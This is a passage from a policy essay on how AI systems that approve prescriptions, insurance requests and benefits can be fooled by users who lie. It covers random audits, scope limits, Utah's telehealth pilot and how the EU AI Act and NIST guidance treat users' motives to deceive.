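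The drawback is that liars want approvals. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants are lying, and 95 of them have learned to give perfect answers. Of the 900 honest applicants, 800 have histories tidy enough for the software to approve.

| | Honest | Lying | Share lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by software | 800 | 95 | 10.6% |
| Passed to a person | 100 | 5 | 4.8% |

The staff spend their time on the group with the smaller share of liars. If they read all 105 files, they would find at most five lies. They could instead expect to find nearly as many by thoroughly investigating a random 5% of the automatic approvals, about 45 files.

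Operators can still leave refusals to humans. They can limit automatic approval to requests that have a small V or that independent records can settle, and investigate some approvals at random. In California, the requester is usually a doctor or hospital that will be paid for the treatment, and providers already shape their records to suit insurers' automated checks. An insurer that automatically approved every plausible request would give them more reason to do so.

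Escalating requests based on suspicion might also raise a legal question under California's SB 1120, which restricts delay as well as denial, because a request that software diverts to a queue has been delayed. Random selection would avoid singling anyone out, but the selected patients would still wait. For urgent care, the insurer could approve the treatment first, then investigate and seek repayment from the provider if the request was false.

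### People who need what the system excludes

Most people who ask for a stimulant, an opioid or help with the rent are probably honest. If an operator excludes these requests because some users lie, the exclusion mostly hurts honest users. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), similarly expected that requiring clinic records would exclude rural patients and people between doctors more often than others. The memorandum adds that new patients in Utah can wait weeks or months.

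Patients excluded from an AI system can still get care from a doctor, but only as well as the human service can provide it. If the wait is three months, sending a patient to a doctor may amount to refusing her care. The memorandum cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Renewal delays can account for only part of those deaths, since people stop taking medicines for many reasons, but an operator that ignores delay will exclude too much.

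The invented stimulant example allows a rough comparison between the harm from lies and the harm from delay. Lies cost an average of $140 per automated request, and 90% of the patients are honest. Even if doctors stopped every lie, excluding these requests from automation would be worthwhile only if the extra delay did less than about $156 of harm to the average honest patient ($140 divided by 0.9). The true threshold is lower because doctors don't stop every lie.

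An operator facing long waits should look for something between automation and exclusion. For example, it could automate renewals for patients with a recent in-person examination and a clean database check, and leave everyone else to doctors. These checks wouldn't stop a patient who sells her own pills, so this approach suits drugs with a moderate V better than drugs with a large V.

### Changing prices and other channels

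A scope based on motive can go out of date quickly. A drug shortage may raise the resale price of an ordinary medicine, a new benefit may make false claims more attractive, and image generators have already made evidence easier to fake. If an inhaler's resale price rose from $10 to $80 during a shortage, a formulary that was sensible in March could be a bad one by May.

The operator can deal with this by recording the estimate of V behind each decision and what change would prompt a review. Someone also needs the authority to act when that change occurs. Utah's agreement allows the director of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to amend Doctronic's protocol in writing after consulting the licensing agency, and the state has removed two drugs during the pilot. A statute that listed particular drugs would be slower to change.

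If an AI system excludes stimulants, some people who wanted to deceive it will try a careless online clinic instead, so the exclusion may prevent little total harm. People who lose access to one supply sometimes turn to a worse one, as the rise in heroin deaths after compulsory database checks suggests. Still, some people won't make the effort to look elsewhere.

Movement between channels within one organisation is easier to prevent. A benefits agency that demands documents online but accepts a plausible story over the phone will soon get more phone calls. The same caps and record checks should apply to both channels. Phone staff can help an honest caller find another document, but they should not have to judge sincerity from a caller's voice.

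### Comparing AI with the people it replaces

Human decision-makers are poor at spotting lies, so it would be unfair to reject an AI system merely because users can fool it. In *Fair-Enough AI*, the legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) argue that anyone proposing to ban or severely limit automated decisions as unfair should first check whether the existing system has the same problem. They count being open to manipulation as a kind of unfairness. In their view, no system can eliminate it, and reducing it will usually make the system worse in some other way.

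The Utah office bases its argument against requiring medical records on a similar comparison. It adds that telehealth companies have renewed prescriptions for years, typically without records from a patient's earlier doctors.

But two systems that are equally good at catching lies can still produce different losses. Suppose a clinic and an app each miss 90% of lies about a drug, and each false approval does $2,000 of harm. One request in 100 is a lie at the clinic, which requires an appointment, compared with one in ten on the app, which takes two minutes. The expected loss is then $18 per request at the clinic and $180 on the app. Bambauer and Zarsky themselves observe that automation shifts manipulation to different people, some of them new. The Utah office acknowledges "an unknown self-selection bias in users" of the pilot, which could include a bias toward dishonest users.

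The comparison can also favour the AI. If the app stops 90% of lies by checking an independent record, its expected loss falls to $20, nearly the same as the clinic's, and patients avoid the appointment. A busy clinic could consult the same record, but software can do so every time. An operator should therefore compare the two services as a whole, including who each attracts and which records each uses, not just how often the AI and a doctor agree on the same cases.

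### When to widen or narrow the scope

The most useful evidence for widening a system's scope is a thorough investigation of randomly chosen approvals. If investigators find no lies among n approvals, the true rate is probably below 3/n, by the standard 95% approximation. So finding no lies in 300 approvals suggests that fewer than 1% of all approvals were based on lies, provided the investigations would have exposed them.

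Whether 1% is low enough depends on the request. With the invented figures for the two drugs, it means a loss of up to 50 cents per atorvastatin approval and up to $20 per stimulant approval. The same clean audit might therefore justify automating atorvastatin approvals but not stimulant approvals. The audit also becomes less reliable over time, because users may learn what story works after the investigators have finished.

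Other changes can give earlier warning:

- Requests for one product rise sharply, for example from 2% to 8% of the total in a month.
- Claims cluster just below a payment limit.
- Different users send near-identical wording or photographs.
- Many applicants drop out when the system asks for a record.
- The resale price rises, or people share successful answers online.

Each of these can have an innocent cause. Requests for allergy drugs rise every spring, and honest applicants may abandon a form because they can't find a document. A sudden change therefore justifies auditing more requests of that kind or temporarily escalating them, but not accusing anyone.

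Operators should also watch for signs that a check is too strict. If reviewers overturn many refusals, or people without a record rarely get help from staff, operators should fix or remove the check. They can do this without letting the system approve more kinds of request.

Some common measures of success don't help detect deception. Utah's agreement sets benchmarks for the share of requests the AI approves, patient satisfaction and the time taken to send a prescription to the pharmacy. These may be useful for running the service, but a patient who lies successfully also gets a quick approval and will probably be satisfied.

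It helps to fix the thresholds before launch, when nobody is under pressure yet to meet an automation target. In Utah, a company can propose its own benchmarks, but the state must approve them and publishes the agreed version, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The same process could cover the results of random audits. Narrowing a deployment's scope should be quicker than widening it, because a successful lie can spread in a day, while good evidence that users are honest takes months to collect.

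### Whether current rules consider motive

The EU's AI Act mainly sorts systems by what they are for and whom they might harm. Annex III, its list of "high-risk" uses, includes deciding whether someone may receive essential public benefits. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of software that flags sickness-benefit applications for possible fraud. It counts as high-risk even though a person investigates the flagged applications, because a flag can delay or prevent payment. According to the law firm summary on Mondaq, human involvement likewise does not change a system's classification under the Commission's draft guidelines.

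The high-risk categories don't closely match users' motives to deceive. The Commission says software for managing health insurance claims falls outside the insurance entry, which covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. A claimant may have as much reason to lie about a medical bill as about a sickness benefit. The credit scoring entry, quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempts systems that detect financial fraud, but software that looks for benefit fraud is high-risk.

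The criteria for adding new uses to the list also leave out motive. *Article 7*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists factors such as a system's autonomy, the severity of possible harm, how much people depend on the outcome and how easily someone can reverse it. Regulators could take lying into account indirectly, as a source of harm, but none of the criteria covers what users gain by it.

That is a reasonable choice for a law meant to protect people from AI systems. Motives change with prices, and an operator couldn't plan around a legal category that changed every month. The gap is more serious in the rules on testing. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit their vulnerabilities, but a claimant who lies through her own account is an authorised user. A regulator might read the article more broadly, because it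 also covers errors that arise from interaction with people and inputs designed to make a model err. But a system that correctly applies its rules to a false statement about income hasn't malfunctioned in the usual sense.

Amendments adopted in 2026 leave this unchanged. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight main changes, including new bans on certain sexual images and a narrower definition of a safety component. None concerns users' motives. The duties for Annex III systems now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

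Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more relevant because it considers attackers. NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are technical, and a presentation by Vassilev lists them as disrupting a system, causing incorrect output, learning private information and getting around restrictions on use. Reporting a false symptom might count as causing incorrect output, but the classification would put someone who lies to get a $5 drug in the same category as someone who lies to get a $3,000 grant.

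NIST is also revising its broader guide, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Bambauer and Zarsky list the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, security and the management of bias. An operator could record users' motives when it assesses safety or security. NIST could usefully add to the revised version a question about what an authorised user gains from making a false statement, and a requirement to test the system on people who have that reason to lie.
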